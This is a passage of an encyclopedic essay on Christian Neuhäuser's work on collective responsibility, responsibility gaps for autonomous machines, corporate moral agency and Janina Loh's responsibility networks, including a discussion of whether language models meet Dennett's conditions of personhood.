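# Christian Neuhäuser on responsibility networks and collective responsibility for autonomous systems

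## Who answers for what an autonomous machine does?

Christian Neuhäuser, professor of political philosophy at TU Dortmund University, holds that robots are not, at present, morally responsible agents, but that people can build them into groups that are. The view grew out of work on the moral responsibility of companies. It bears on a problem with autonomous systems, which are machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, that select their behaviour without a human directing each step. When such a machine injures someone, its maker may not have foreseen what it would do, its owner may have had no way to stop it, and blaming the machine seems pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for the harm.

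### Matthias's argument

Much of the debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from ordinary practice. An operator who runs a machine according to the manufacturer's specification accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The manufacturer hands over control through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

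Machines that learn upset this division, because they go on changing their own rules after they leave the factory. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over what led to it and knew the relevant facts.
2. No human being, whether designer, manufacturer or operator, sufficiently controls or foresees the behaviour of a machine that learns while in use.
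3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the responsibility either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, no one is responsible for it.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, trace the first step, that responsibility requires control and knowledge, to the third book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Neuhäuser has pointed to the same source. Aristotle held that force and ignorance make an action involuntary. We cannot reproach a man for going where the wind carries him, and someone who hands over a poisoned drink believing it to be medicine has not committed murder. The excuse of force gives rise to the control condition, that the agent could decide freely and had alternatives, and the excuse of ignorance to the knowledge condition, that the agent knew the particular facts surrounding the action. Matthias accepts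 both conditions, leaves the free will debate aside, and for most purposes treats moral and legal responsibility together.

Matthias uses cases to support the second step. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and nobody finds this troubling; society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, choosing its route from stored images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered on Mars.

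The other cases happen in everyday settings. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. A robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. A program used in a rural clinic with no pathologist diagnoses a healthy patient with lung cancer.

How much control the programmer loses depends on the technique. In a traditional expert system, the rules are stored as readable statements that a programmer can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can only run test cases and observe the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further because it removes the line between training and use. The machine cannot learn without making errors, so its designer has to permit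 them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. An agent that moves around the internet or another planet may go wrong long before its maker finds out.

Matthias makes a good case that nobody can foresee the particular thing a learning machine will do, but it is less clear that nobody is therefore responsible. He considers the reply that manufacturers know statistically how their machines will behave (for example, that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance) and dismisses it in a footnote, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. But people often answer for risks they knew about only in general. A driver who speeds through a village, for example, does not know which child will step into the road. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* adaptive lifts without proper warning,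 though he regards that as a separate matter. The cancer program fits his argument worst. Its designers knew that it would give false alarms and preferred them to missed tumours, so if anything excuses them, it is that they chose well, not that they were ignorant.

The third step is not Matthias's own. He declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because he takes the gap to concern the human side of the relation between people and machines. He says that we must attribute the faulty *behaviour* to the machine, but this does not make the machine responsible for it. His argument therefore shows only that no human is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä supply the missing premise about the machine. They write that even if machines had the right sort of control and knowledge, machines would not seem to qualify as moral agents. Philosophers disagree about what moral agency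 requires (the candidates include personhood, consciousness, emotion and sensitivity to moral reasons), but most agree that present-day robots do not have it.

Matthias's example of the remote-controlled Mars vehicle shows that he accepts some accidents for which nobody is to blame. He worries that such cases are becoming more common and that society cannot realistically give the machines up. He thinks this threatens the consistency of our moral practice and the basis of legal liability. The difference between the old cases and the new ones looks like one of scale, and he does not explain why insurance, which covers the old ones, could not cover the new ones. The most likely answer is that people who have been harmed want more than money from an insurance fund. They also want someone to explain, apologise or change something.

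### Agents, patients and the two directions of responsibility

A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being or thing whose treatment matters morally. A woman who promises to feed her neighbour's cat and forgets is responsible for letting the neighbour down, because she is a moral agent. The cat is a moral patient because its hunger matters, but it is not a moral agent, so nobody would blame it for scratching the sofa.

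The woman is also a moral patient, but Neuhäuser thinks something could be an agent without being a patient, because the two statuses may depend on different properties, such as rationality for agents and sentience for patients. Companies are his main example. In *Unternehmen zur Verantwortung erziehen*, a review of his book on the subject, Barbara Bleisch (2011) reports that he counts them as moral actors but denies them dignity and moral rights, since they can neither feel nor suffer. Whether a robot is an agent and whether it is a patient are therefore separate questions.

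"Responsible" is also ambiguous about time. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for something that has happened, typically through blame, punishment or compensation. Forward-looking responsibility means having the task of bringing something about or preventing it. Janina Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, illustrates the first with a thief who must answer to a judge for a stolen book. Parents' responsibility for their children's well-being is of the second kind. Loh also points out that one sentence can have both meanings. "Humans are responsible for climate change" can mean that they caused it or that they have the job of doing something about it.

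Matthias always asks who is responsible after the event, when the vehicle is already in the hole or the child is already hurt. Even if he is right that nobody is, somebody may still have the task of making sure the robot dog does not gallop indoors again, and this person need not have been at fault the first time. The control and knowledge conditions still apply, since it makes no sense to give people tasks they cannot carry out, but they are easier to meet. A manufacturer who could not have predicted the gallop can still limit the robot's speed once a child has been hurt.

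Political philosophers make the same move in debates about structural injustice, which is injustice that seems to come from the impersonal workings of social arrangements, with no obvious culprit. Iris Marion Young, the leading theorist of the subject, argued that people should be responsible for it mainly in forward-looking ways, by remedying it, and should not be liable for having created it. This is Robert Goodin and Christian Barry's summary of her view in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*. Neuhäuser has also written about structural injustice.

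### Three things called collective responsibility

When no single person is responsible for what a machine does, several people may be responsible together. Hakli and Mäkelä note that philosophers discussed responsibility gaps in groups of people well before they discussed them in machines, but they doubt that appealing to collective responsibility helps with machines. "Collective responsibility" can mean at least three things, and a case from the opening pages of Neuhäuser's *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure* ("Companies as moral actors", 2011) helps to separate them. In 2008 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse gave away 200,000 footballs ahead of the European Championship. Critics then alleged that children in Pakistan had stitched many of them for 39 Swiss centimes each. The bank's supplier had passed the work on to rural families. Credit Suisse had a code of conduct that ruled out child labour,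 and Neuhäuser is certain that nobody at the bank knowingly authorised any.

One possibility is to blame the bank. This is corporate responsibility, which an organisation itself bears in addition to the responsibility of its members. It requires that the organisation can act in its own right. As Bleisch explains, Neuhäuser thinks that churches, states, armies and companies can, because they are institutions with fixed rules, but that a mere collection of people cannot.

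Alternatively, one might hold individuals responsible, such as a buyer who placed the order without asking questions and a manager who never had the code enforced. In this account, called shared responsibility, each person bears a part and nothing is left over for "the bank". The account is hard to apply when every individual contribution is small or excusable but the result is terrible.

Or one might look beyond the bank to the supplier, the middlemen, the customers and the governments concerned. Together they form a responsibility network, in which each member's responsibilities depend on its role and abilities. The network has no board and no procedure for making joint decisions. It can contain companies that are responsible as companies, and individuals who share responsibility with one another, but it does not follow that the network is itself an agent that one could blame. If mere collectives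 cannot bear responsibility, as Neuhäuser says in the book's preface, then presumably a network without a decision procedure cannot either, and the responsibility must lie with its members.

The responsibility network is the concept that matters most for machines. Loh writes that she adopts it from Neuhäuser and elaborates on it, and much of what English-speaking readers know about responsibility networks is her elaboration. Her main example is road traffic, where the parties include drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers, driving instructors and pedestrians.

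### Neuhäuser's texts

Neuhäuser was born in 1977 and studied philosophy in Göttingen, Berlin and Hong Kong. According to TU Dortmund's page *Prof. Dr. Christian Neuhäuser*, he also worked as a project manager at a large American internet company. He earned his doctorate at the University of Potsdam with a thesis on corporations as moral actors, and later held posts in Bochum and Lucerne. Most of his work is on dignity, wealth, justice and the economy. The university's list of his publications includes none of his three texts on robots and artificial intelligence.

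The thesis became the 2011 book, in which Neuhäuser asks whether we can hold companies themselves responsible, or only the people who run them, and for what. He says in the preface that he began the work convinced that a company's responsibility could only be the shared responsibility of individuals, but that the argument led him to the opposite view. The book also has sections on responsibility gaps inside companies and on the "net of responsibility", so he had both ideas before he wrote about robots.

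Neuhäuser's 2012 essay "Künstliche Intelligenz und ihr moralischer Standpunkt" ("Artificial Intelligence and Its Moral Standpoint") takes the term "moral standpoint" from his work on companies. He counts companies as moral actors partly because they can take up the moral standpoint, even if they seldom do.

"Roboter und moralische Verantwortung" ("Robots and Moral Responsibility") appeared in 2014 in Eric Hilgendorf's collection *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral*, which is about whether existing legal and moral concepts fit the dealings between people and machines or whether new ones are needed. *Structural Injustice and the Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility*, also from 2014, discusses who should do which part of the work of remedying structural injustice. It is easy to miss because TU Dortmund lists it under the title of the journal volume, "Forward-looking Collective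 Responsibility"; Philosophie.ch's entry *Christian Neuhäuser* gives the correct title.

In his 2015 English chapter, "Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward", Neuhäuser argues that at the moment we have no reason to understand robots as agents with moral responsibility. He spends most of the chapter defending this view and proposes integrating robots into responsible groups only at the end. The chapter does not cite Matthias's paper, so readers have to work out for themselves which of the four steps Neuhäuser would reject.

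## Companies as moral actors and responsibility for the future

In his writing on business and global justice, Neuhäuser argues that a company can itself have moral duties, and that someone can be responsible for putting a harm right without being to blame for it. He developed these ideas with lay-offs, car emissions, child labour and fair trade in mind, but they also matter for robots.

### What makes a company a moral actor

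Neuhäuser, in *Drei Dimensionen der Verantwortung von Konsumenten und Unternehmen* ("Three Dimensions of the Responsibility of Consumers and Companies", 2012), treats responsibility as a four-place relation in which someone is responsible *to* someone, *for* something, *by* some standard. For example, a sportswear company might be responsible to the moral community for the working conditions of the people who stitch its footballs, by the standard of human rights. In everyday speech we can call even a storm responsible for fallen trees, but a bearer of moral responsibility must act intentionally and freely, because only then can it take up the moral standpoint and direct its conduct accordingly.

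According to Bleisch, the 2011 book gives three reasons for thinking that companies are moral actors. Companies are subjects in law, and some countries prosecute them. People blame them in public debate. And companies respond to the blame, from which Neuhäuser concludes that they understand the language of morality. The first two reasons show only how people treat companies. The third is better because it concerns what companies do themselves. Much of what they say in reply is public relations, and Neuhäuser himself complains that companies pay for benefit concerts and school projects while taking more care to hide the harm they do. But his claim concerns only what companies are able to do, and even a company that fakes moral concern has to understand what morality demands.

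A company must also be able to intend things. Neuhäuser finds its intentions in its plans, which its staff write down in mission statements, strategies and annual reports. He draws on Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action who understands intentions as plans. When two friends carry a piano upstairs, each intends that they do it together. In Bleisch's account of the book, a sales assistant at a clothing chain instead thinks "the company intends that I, as its employee, sell a lot of clothes", not merely "you and I intend that we sell them". Neuhäuser adds that employees attribute these plans to the company in a collective process that cannot be reduced to what each of them attributes separately. The employees then feel obliged to follow the plans.

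Moral reasons enter a company in the same way. Employees can take up the moral standpoint on its behalf and write their conclusions into its plans. The Credit Suisse code of conduct, for example, ruled out child labour. A buyer who checks a supplier against the code is acting on the bank's moral reason, whether or not she cares about child labour herself. If the bank tightens its purchasing rules after a scandal, it changes what its buyers will do, including those it has not yet hired.

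Peter French had reached a similar conclusion in 1979. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. When the directors vote as the rules prescribe, the company has acted, and for its own reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) adds an argument from the logic of voting. Suppose three directors agree to inspect a supplier if the risk of child labour is serious and an inspection would reveal it. Anna accepts both conditions. Ben thinks the risk is serious but an inspection would not reveal it. Carla thinks an inspection would work but the risk is small. Each condition has a majority of two to one, yet only Anna wants an inspection. If the board's rules require it to vote on each condition and follow the results, it will order an inspection that most directors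 oppose. The board's judgement is therefore not simply the judgement of most of its members.

Neuhäuser says he agrees with much in French and in List and Pettit but criticizes them in some respects. Unlike theirs, his argument starts with how employees understand their own work. He also rejects French's further claim that a company is a moral person.

### Managers and employees

Neuhäuser illustrates a problem with holding only managers responsible through the case of Josef Ackermann, head of Deutsche Bank. In early 2005 Ackermann announced a 17 per cent return for the previous year, a target of 25 per cent and the loss of 6,400 jobs. Critics directed their anger at him, which Neuhäuser thinks made him look like a scapegoat for something the whole bank was doing.

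Neuhäuser argues more generally that individuals inside companies often lack the information, the authority or the clearly assigned duties to change anything on their own. Bleisch gives his example of a board member who realises that the company has damaged the environment, but who may be unable to make this public or release the money for repairs. Neuhäuser thinks that demanding that such people put things right alone is demanding "moral heroism", which we may not ask of anyone. Employees also face conflicting demands from the company and from morality, and this conflict goes away only if critics put pressure on the company's plans.

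Neuhäuser says that corporate and individual responsibility overlap, and that the pressures of working in a company limit what we can expect of people but do not eliminate it. The argument from heroism applies much more strongly to a board member whose colleagues outvote her than to a chief executive who set the target.

He also compares companies to small children, who learn to behave morally by following rules, and he wants reforms to the law and to companies' internal organisation to give companies practice. The comparison is awkward because we usually excuse small children, and in his 2015 chapter on robots Neuhäuser denies that acting out of sympathy is enough to make a small child a moral agent. The comparison works better as a point about motivation. A company can already understand what morality requires, but it needs outside pressure to comply.

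### Duties without rights

French calls companies "persons", which suggests that they have moral claims of their own. Neuhäuser reserves the word for beings with dignity and moral rights, which rules companies out, and Bleisch finds this convincing. On this view, a court that breaks up a bank cannot wrong the bank itself, though it may wrong the bank's staff or savers.

In the robot chapter, Neuhäuser separates moral agents from moral patients. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders held that the two statuses must be linked in some way, but he replies in a note that being a moral agent may depend on rationality and being a moral patient on sentience.

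The separation makes it hard to see what punishing companies achieves if they cannot suffer. One of the epigraphs in Neuhäuser's book is a remark by Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, who doubted that corporations have consciences, since they have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The best answer available to Neuhäuser is that blame and fines can change a company's plans even though they cannot make it suffer.

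### Can only individuals be responsible?

Many philosophers think that calling a company guilty is at best a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces this view to Max Weber, who argued that groups cannot think or form intentions, and to H. D. Lewis, who called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did.

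Lewis's complaint does not apply to Neuhäuser's view. Blaming Credit Suisse for the footballs does not mean blaming its cashiers, although a court fine against the bank would affect its shareholders. Weber's objection is harder to answer. David Cooper points out that a club or a nation stays the same while its members change, so we cannot translate statements about it into statements about particular people. French notes that some descriptions, such as "disbanded", fit only groups. But a crowd can disperse, which no single person can do, and Neuhäuser does not think that a crowd can bear responsibility, so he still has to show that companies act.

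Neuhäuser bases this on companies' plans. Employees guide their work by what the company intends, and he thinks that someone who recognises only individual intentions cannot account for this. But an individualist can plausibly reply that the employees' *beliefs* about the company's plans explain their behaviour just as well. Worshippers may organise their lives around a god's plan, and this does not show that the god exists. The case for the company is stronger, because its plans are recorded in documents and procedures that people can look up, amend and enforce. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Bratman's theory explains how people share intentions without supplying a group agent that one could blame, so Neuhäuser needs another basis for that agent. Bleisch remarks that Neuhäuser's case is less a strict argument than a reconstruction of what he seems to find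 in the world, and that other reconstructions might look just as sensible.

Matthew Baddorf objects that anything with a mind must be conscious, that groups are not conscious, and that they therefore cannot be accountable. Neuhäuser agrees that companies feel nothing, so the two disagree about whether responsibility requires feeling. Baddorf's position is stronger if blame is meant to produce remorse, but a company seems a suitable target if blame is meant to get a decision reversed. Responsibility for future tasks is less of a problem, because one can have a task without feeling guilty.

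### Young on injustice without a culprit

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. She already commutes more than three hours a day by bus, so she looks for a home closer to work but cannot afford one. She then spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live further out. After two months she finds a small flat, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she now risks homelessness.

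Young thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice, but nobody in the story has done anything unusual. The landlord sold a building, young professionals wanted to live in the centre, and the letting agent even went out of his way to help. The injustice is structural because it results from many people acting within accepted rules.

What Young calls the liability model of responsibility cannot deal with such cases. It looks for an agent whose action caused the harm, and it normally excuses those who acted involuntarily or in excusable ignorance. These are much the same conditions that produce Matthias's responsibility gap. Young keeps the liability model for landlords who discriminate or let their buildings decay. For the rest she proposes what she later called the social connection model. It differs in five ways, as Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, sets out:

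- It does not single out a few guilty parties. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce the injustice is responsible.
- It questions the normal background conditions, where the liability model looks for departures from them.
- It looks mainly to the future.
- The participants share the responsibility.
- They can discharge it only by acting together.

In the case of sweatshops, the model covers people who buy the clothes and even people who try to avoid buying them. It can also cover the victims. Young thinks people in Sandy's position should often take the lead, because they have the most at stake and can best judge how a proposed remedy would work. She avoids blame partly because people who are accused tend to defend themselves and look for someone else to accuse.

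### Who should do what?

If everyone connected with an injustice is responsible, each person still needs to know what to do. In her 2003 lecture, Young suggests that people consider their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, the privileges they draw from it and their interest in ending it. The political philosopher David Miller offers a different list in "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), where he asks who has to remedy a bad situation. Someone may have the task because they caused the harm, were morally at fault, are able to fix it, or belong to the same community as the people who suffer. No single ground is enough, since culprits could leave the repairs to whoever was most competent if only ability mattered, and victims would get nothing from a dead or penniless culprit if only causing the harm did. Miller therefore keeps all four grounds and asks who has the strongest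 overall connection to the people in need, though he gives no formula for weighing the grounds.

In the football case, the supplier that passed the stitching on to rural families helped to cause the child labour, and was at fault if it knew what would happen. Credit Suisse contributed by placing the order, and it had the money and bargaining power to insist on better conditions. The Pakistani government shares a political community with the children and can provide schools and inspectors. A fan who picked up a free ball has almost no connection by any of these measures. So the bank might pay for proper checks and adult wages while the government provides the schools, and neither has to wait until it is settled who was most to blame. The two theories differ on a rich bank that never ordered a football. Miller could give it some responsibility because it is able to help, while Young could do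 so only if it took part in the processes that led to the child labour.

Beck finds Young's parameters too vague and notes that they can conflict. For example, countries that export fossil fuels have plenty of power and privilege, but also a financial interest in carrying on as before. He also doubts that Young can exclude blame from her account, since someone who could easily help to remedy an injustice but refuses seems blameworthy. I think this is right to the extent that people hardly have a task if they can ignore it without fault. Goodin and Barry likewise reject Young's contrast between individual responsibility for past injustice and collective responsibility for preventing future injustice.

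Neuhäuser's book assigns tasks to companies partly by what each is good at. Drug companies should help to fight diseases that mainly affect poor countries, and clothing firms should work for better pay for seamstresses. Bleisch objects that although "ought" implies "can", being able to help does not create a duty to help, and that the duty might belong to the states concerned. She raises a similar problem for his suggestion that those who profit from injustice have a special responsibility. Aid workers owe their jobs to wars, but it would be absurd to say that they profit wrongfully from war. Miller's longer list helps a little, because it makes ability only one of several grounds for responsibility.

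Neuhäuser argues that companies usually have some freedom to act responsibly, even when they object that competitors would undercut them. They can pass the extra cost on to customers and advertise the reason, or act jointly with other firms in the industry so that no firm loses by going first.

Neuhäuser's 2014 paper is about the distribution of forward-looking responsibility. He cites both *Group Agency* and Young's *Inclusion and Democracy*, which suggests that he was applying the idea of corporate agency to structural injustice. He had partly addressed the question of distribution in 2012, when he argued that responsibility varies with people's room for action, so that someone on a low income has less responsibility to buy fair-trade goods. Consumers as such cannot bear responsibility as a group, because they do not coordinate their actions. They do have a responsibility to organise, however,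 and he expects a few to lead and many to follow. Companies can also assign responsibility to others, for example by urging competitors and customers to change. He grants that one driver's emissions make no difference to the climate, but thinks that drivers and carmakers can still press for better laws.

Like Young, Neuhäuser wants to be sparing with blame, though he allows for naming and shaming when companies seriously violate human rights. He worries that when many people share responsibility, each will assign it to somebody else, but he does not worry that sharing it makes it disappear. He says the important thing is to distribute it fairly.

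### From companies to machines

Neuhäuser's 2015 chapter on robots cites his book on companies, two papers by Miller and two works by Young. The following application of their ideas to machines is an interpretation, not a summary of his argument.

In Matthias's example of the galloping robot dog, the engineers who designed it may have left the firm, but the firm can still adopt a plan to slow the dog down, collect reports of accidents and pay for the necessary changes. If companies are moral actors, this can be the firm's own duty and not just a favour that its current staff choose to do. If ability or profit can be a ground for assigning such a task, nobody has to prove first that the firm was careless. The dog's owners have the smaller task of keeping it away from small children until the firm has fixed it.

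Young's model fits this case less well than Miller's principles do. She designed it for harms that arise when thousands of people act normally, whereas a single accident with a robot dog involves one manufacturer and one household. She would want to check for ordinary liability first. The model fits better where many machines each behave acceptably but together cause trouble, as when a steady stream of careful self-driving cars makes a street almost impossible to cross on foot.

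## How robots fit into a responsibility network

So far, people and companies have had all the duties and the robot dog has had none. Neuhäuser defends this arrangement in his 2015 chapter, where he asks whether robots can be responsible in the traditional sense of deserving punishment or reward.

### Dennett's conditions of personhood

Neuhäuser bases his argument on Daniel Dennett's theory of personhood. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett discusses six conditions that a being must meet to be a person:

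1. It is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain attitude towards it, treating it as a person.
4. It can take the same attitude towards them.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious of itself.

Dennett thinks the first three conditions come together and are easy to meet. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. The other conditions are harder to meet, and each builds on the one before. To return the treatment it receives, a being needs some view of what others believe and want. To use language, it must also intend others to recognise what it means. Self-consciousness, for Dennett, is roughly the ability to question one's own desires, as a smoker does when she wishes she did not want to smoke.

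Neuhäuser opens his chapter with a scene from the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that fits the third of Dennett's six conditions. The commander of a spaceship has learned that a member of his crew was a machine, and he protests that she was a living person aboard his ship for almost two years and "couldn't have been just a machine". His attitude satisfies only that one condition.

In his notes, Neuhäuser writes more about language than about anything else. He thinks it is not enough for signals to have content, because animal signals also have content in a sense. Speakers can also refer to the same thing in different ways without realising it. For example, someone may know of Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, and of the logician Charles Dodgson, but not know that they are the same man. Neuhäuser also mentions Cleverbot, a free online chatbot, and says that anyone who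 knows it is a machine can easily see that it is not human.

Neuhäuser probably uses "person" in two senses, which would explain the seeming unfairness of asking robots to meet conditions of personhood while counting companies as moral actors but not as persons. Companies lack dignity and moral rights, so they are not persons in the first sense. The second sense comes from Dennett, whose conditions are mostly about reasoning and communicating, and a company can do both through its employees. When a clothing firm receives a complaint about child labour, its staff can read it, argue about it and reply, but a robot has no staff to do this for it.

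### Weaker kinds of moral agency

Several philosophers have proposed weaker kinds of moral agency that a robot could have without being a person. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), grade machines by their independence and their sensitivity to moral values. Sombetzki (Loh's earlier surname) explains the scale in *Roboterethik* (2016). A hammer has neither quality. A gun with a child lock has a little sensitivity to values but no independence, while an autopilot is fairly independent but not very sensitive to values. Wallach and Allen say that a machine like the autopilot has "operational" morality, because its designers and users still control it completely. A machine has "functional" morality if it can assess moral problems and respond to them. It doesn't have to understand them as a human would, but it must behave as if it did.

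James Moor (2006) classifies machines by the role ethics plays in them. Some only have ethical effects, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that replaced young boys. Others have ethics built into their design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. A third kind would reason with ethical principles. Full ethical agents, such as adult humans, also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

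Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) define moral agency without reference to the mind. Windisch (2019) explains in *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung* that they regard free will and intentionality as unsolved problems in the philosophy of mind and therefore as poor tests for robots. In their view, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and it is a moral agent if its actions can be morally good or evil.

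Neuhäuser argues that all these proposals fail, at least for robots as engineers were then developing them. He thinks they underestimate the practical character of morality and the problem of reasonable disagreement about it. Informed, sincere people still disagree about what is right, and a moral agent has to be able to deal with this by deliberating about the moral value of its own reasons. An agent that cannot do this acts only for reasons that happen to be in line with morality.

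MedEthEx, one of Wallach and Allen's examples of functional morality, can illustrate the objection, although Neuhäuser does not apply it to this program. MedEthEx advises doctors on medical dilemmas, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change her mind. It balances principles such as respect for the patient's choice and concern for her health, and it learned how to balance them from experts' verdicts on sample cases. Suppose a doctor objects that the program gives too little weight to the patient's choice. The program cannot consider whether the doctor is right, and it will keep giving the same advice until somebody retrains it.

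Catrin Misselhorn, who edited the volume containing Neuhäuser's chapter, disagrees. According to Neuhäuser, she thinks that anyone able to act for moral reasons is a moral agent. A toddler who gives a crying friend her teddy bear out of sympathy would then be a moral agent, and a robot could be one too. Neuhäuser replies that such an agent cannot deliberate about its reasons. He requires only the ability to deliberate, which adults have even when they help someone without deliberating.

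Neuhäuser and Misselhorn agree that robots cannot be blamed. In *Roboterethik*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Misselhorn calls autonomous machines morally relevant agents "in a limited sense". People can delegate decisions to them, but the machines bear no moral responsibility because they lack free will, intention and knowledge, among other things. Misselhorn thus separates moral agency from responsibility, which Neuhäuser does not. This disagreement makes little difference to someone who wants to know whom to hold responsible for an accident.

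### What language models change

Neuhäuser limited his verdict to robots "at the moment", and some of Dennett's conditions look different now, most clearly where language is concerned. When Neuhäuser was writing, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had recently been said to pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and has to tell a machine from a human. It had posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled about a third of its judges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a harder version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the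 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

The test measures only imitation, but language models can also handle Neuhäuser's example by explaining why a reader might believe that Carroll wrote *Alice* without believing that Dodgson did. The models of 2025 and 2026 also solve long problems step by step, which is relevant to rationality, and many users treat them as companions, which is relevant to the attitude of others. It is less clear whether the models can return that attitude. They often predict correctly what a user believes and wants, but this may not amount to treating the user as a person. Self-consciousness remains the most doubtful condition. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh found it hard to see how a machine could achieve even a functional equivalent of wanting to have different desires.

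Of these conditions, the argument from disagreement requires rationality and language, because a being cannot weigh other people's moral reasons unless it can reason and understand what they say. It does not require that a machine can pass for human or that anyone treats it as a person. In 2015, Neuhäuser could exclude robots by pointing out that they could not discuss a moral question at all. But a language model can set out both sides of a dispute about a patient's refusal, respond to an objection and revise its advice. To exclude it, he would have to show that this is not real deliberation.

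He could ask whether the arguments affect what the system does. If a model drops its advice as soon as a user complains, without hearing any new reason, its earlier arguments were not guiding it. The case for excluding it is much weaker if it changes its advice only when the reasons change, and acts on the result. Saying that developers gave the model its values would not strengthen that case, because people get many of their values from their upbringing, and Sombetzki remarks that one could regard programming as a "hard" form of upbringing. The sixth condition may matter after all, since deliberating about one's own reasons is close to what Dennett means by self-consciousness.

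### Robots in responsible groups

At the end of the 2015 chapter, Neuhäuser proposes that people integrate robots into responsible groups without thinking of the robots as moral agents. The result is a hybrid group, one that acts through both human members and machines.

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to pack each patient's tablets. A pharmacist checks a sample of the packets and a nurse hands them out. The robot packs a wrong dose, the pharmacist does not check that packet, and a patient falls ill. Neuhäuser argues that companies can act and bear responsibility. If a hospital can too, then it gave the patient the wrong dose and has to answer for it, even though no member of staff chose that dose.

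This gives the robot a part in what the group does. Its mistakes count as the hospital's mistakes, so the hospital cannot treat them like damage from a storm. But the robot does not owe the patient an apology, and punishing it makes no sense. Its place in the group also does not make it a moral patient, since it can pack tablets without being sentient. Hakli and Mäkelä read the chapter as going further and giving the robot some responsibility for its part, but in his summary Neuhäuser says only that robots can be integrated.

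The hospital is a convenient example because it has managers, rules and a budget. A self-driving car, its owner, a software firm abroad and the licensing authority have no common rules for making decisions, so they are not a group that can act. The answer that works for the hospital therefore does not apply to them, although they can still form a network.

### Loh's elaboration of the network

*Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (Loh 2018) cites Neuhäuser's 2014 essay on robots as the source of the concept of a responsibility network. Loh first used the concept, at Wulf Loh's suggestion, in a joint chapter on self-driving cars, *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* (Loh and Loh 2017). The rule, list of features and account of the machine's place that follow are Loh's specification of the concept.

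According to Loh's rule, everyone involved is responsible to the extent that they can communicate, act autonomously and judge. Autonomy includes knowing the likely consequences, understanding the context and having some influence over what happens. These abilities come in degrees, so responsibility does too. For example, a learner driver who has had three lessons is less responsible than her instructor.

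The rule determines how much responsibility someone can bear, but not what they are responsible for. A retired judge crossing the road has excellent judgement, but she is not responsible for the brakes of the approaching car. Loh fills this gap with roles, which connect people to what they have to answer for. The mechanic is responsible for the brakes because he agreed to service the car. A closely related question is how to distribute duties, which Miller and Young answer more fully.

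In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh lists six features of responsibility networks:

1. They are enormous.
2. It is very hard to say who is responsible, to whom, or by what standards.
3. It may be unclear whether anyone can define concrete responsibilities at all.
4. They combine several different responsibilities.
5. The same party can have different positions in different responsibilities.
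6. Positions can overlap within a single responsibility.

Besides road traffic, Loh's examples are the climate and the global financial market. The second and third features describe a difficulty, and the fourth describes a possible way to deal with it. Nobody can answer for road traffic as a whole, but we can divide it into smaller matters that people can answer for, such as getting people safely from one place to another, designing pleasant streets and preparing young drivers for the moral problems they will meet. Parents illustrate the sixth feature, although a family is not a network. They are responsible for their children's well-being, and the children are also the reason they have this responsibility.

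To work out where the machine fits, Loh distinguishes five elements of responsibility. When a book is stolen, the thief is the subject, the theft is the object, the judge is the authority, the book's owner is the addressee and the criminal code is the standard. The addressee is the one affected and gives the responsibility its purpose. Neuhäuser's 2012 account has four elements, and the addressee is not a separate one.

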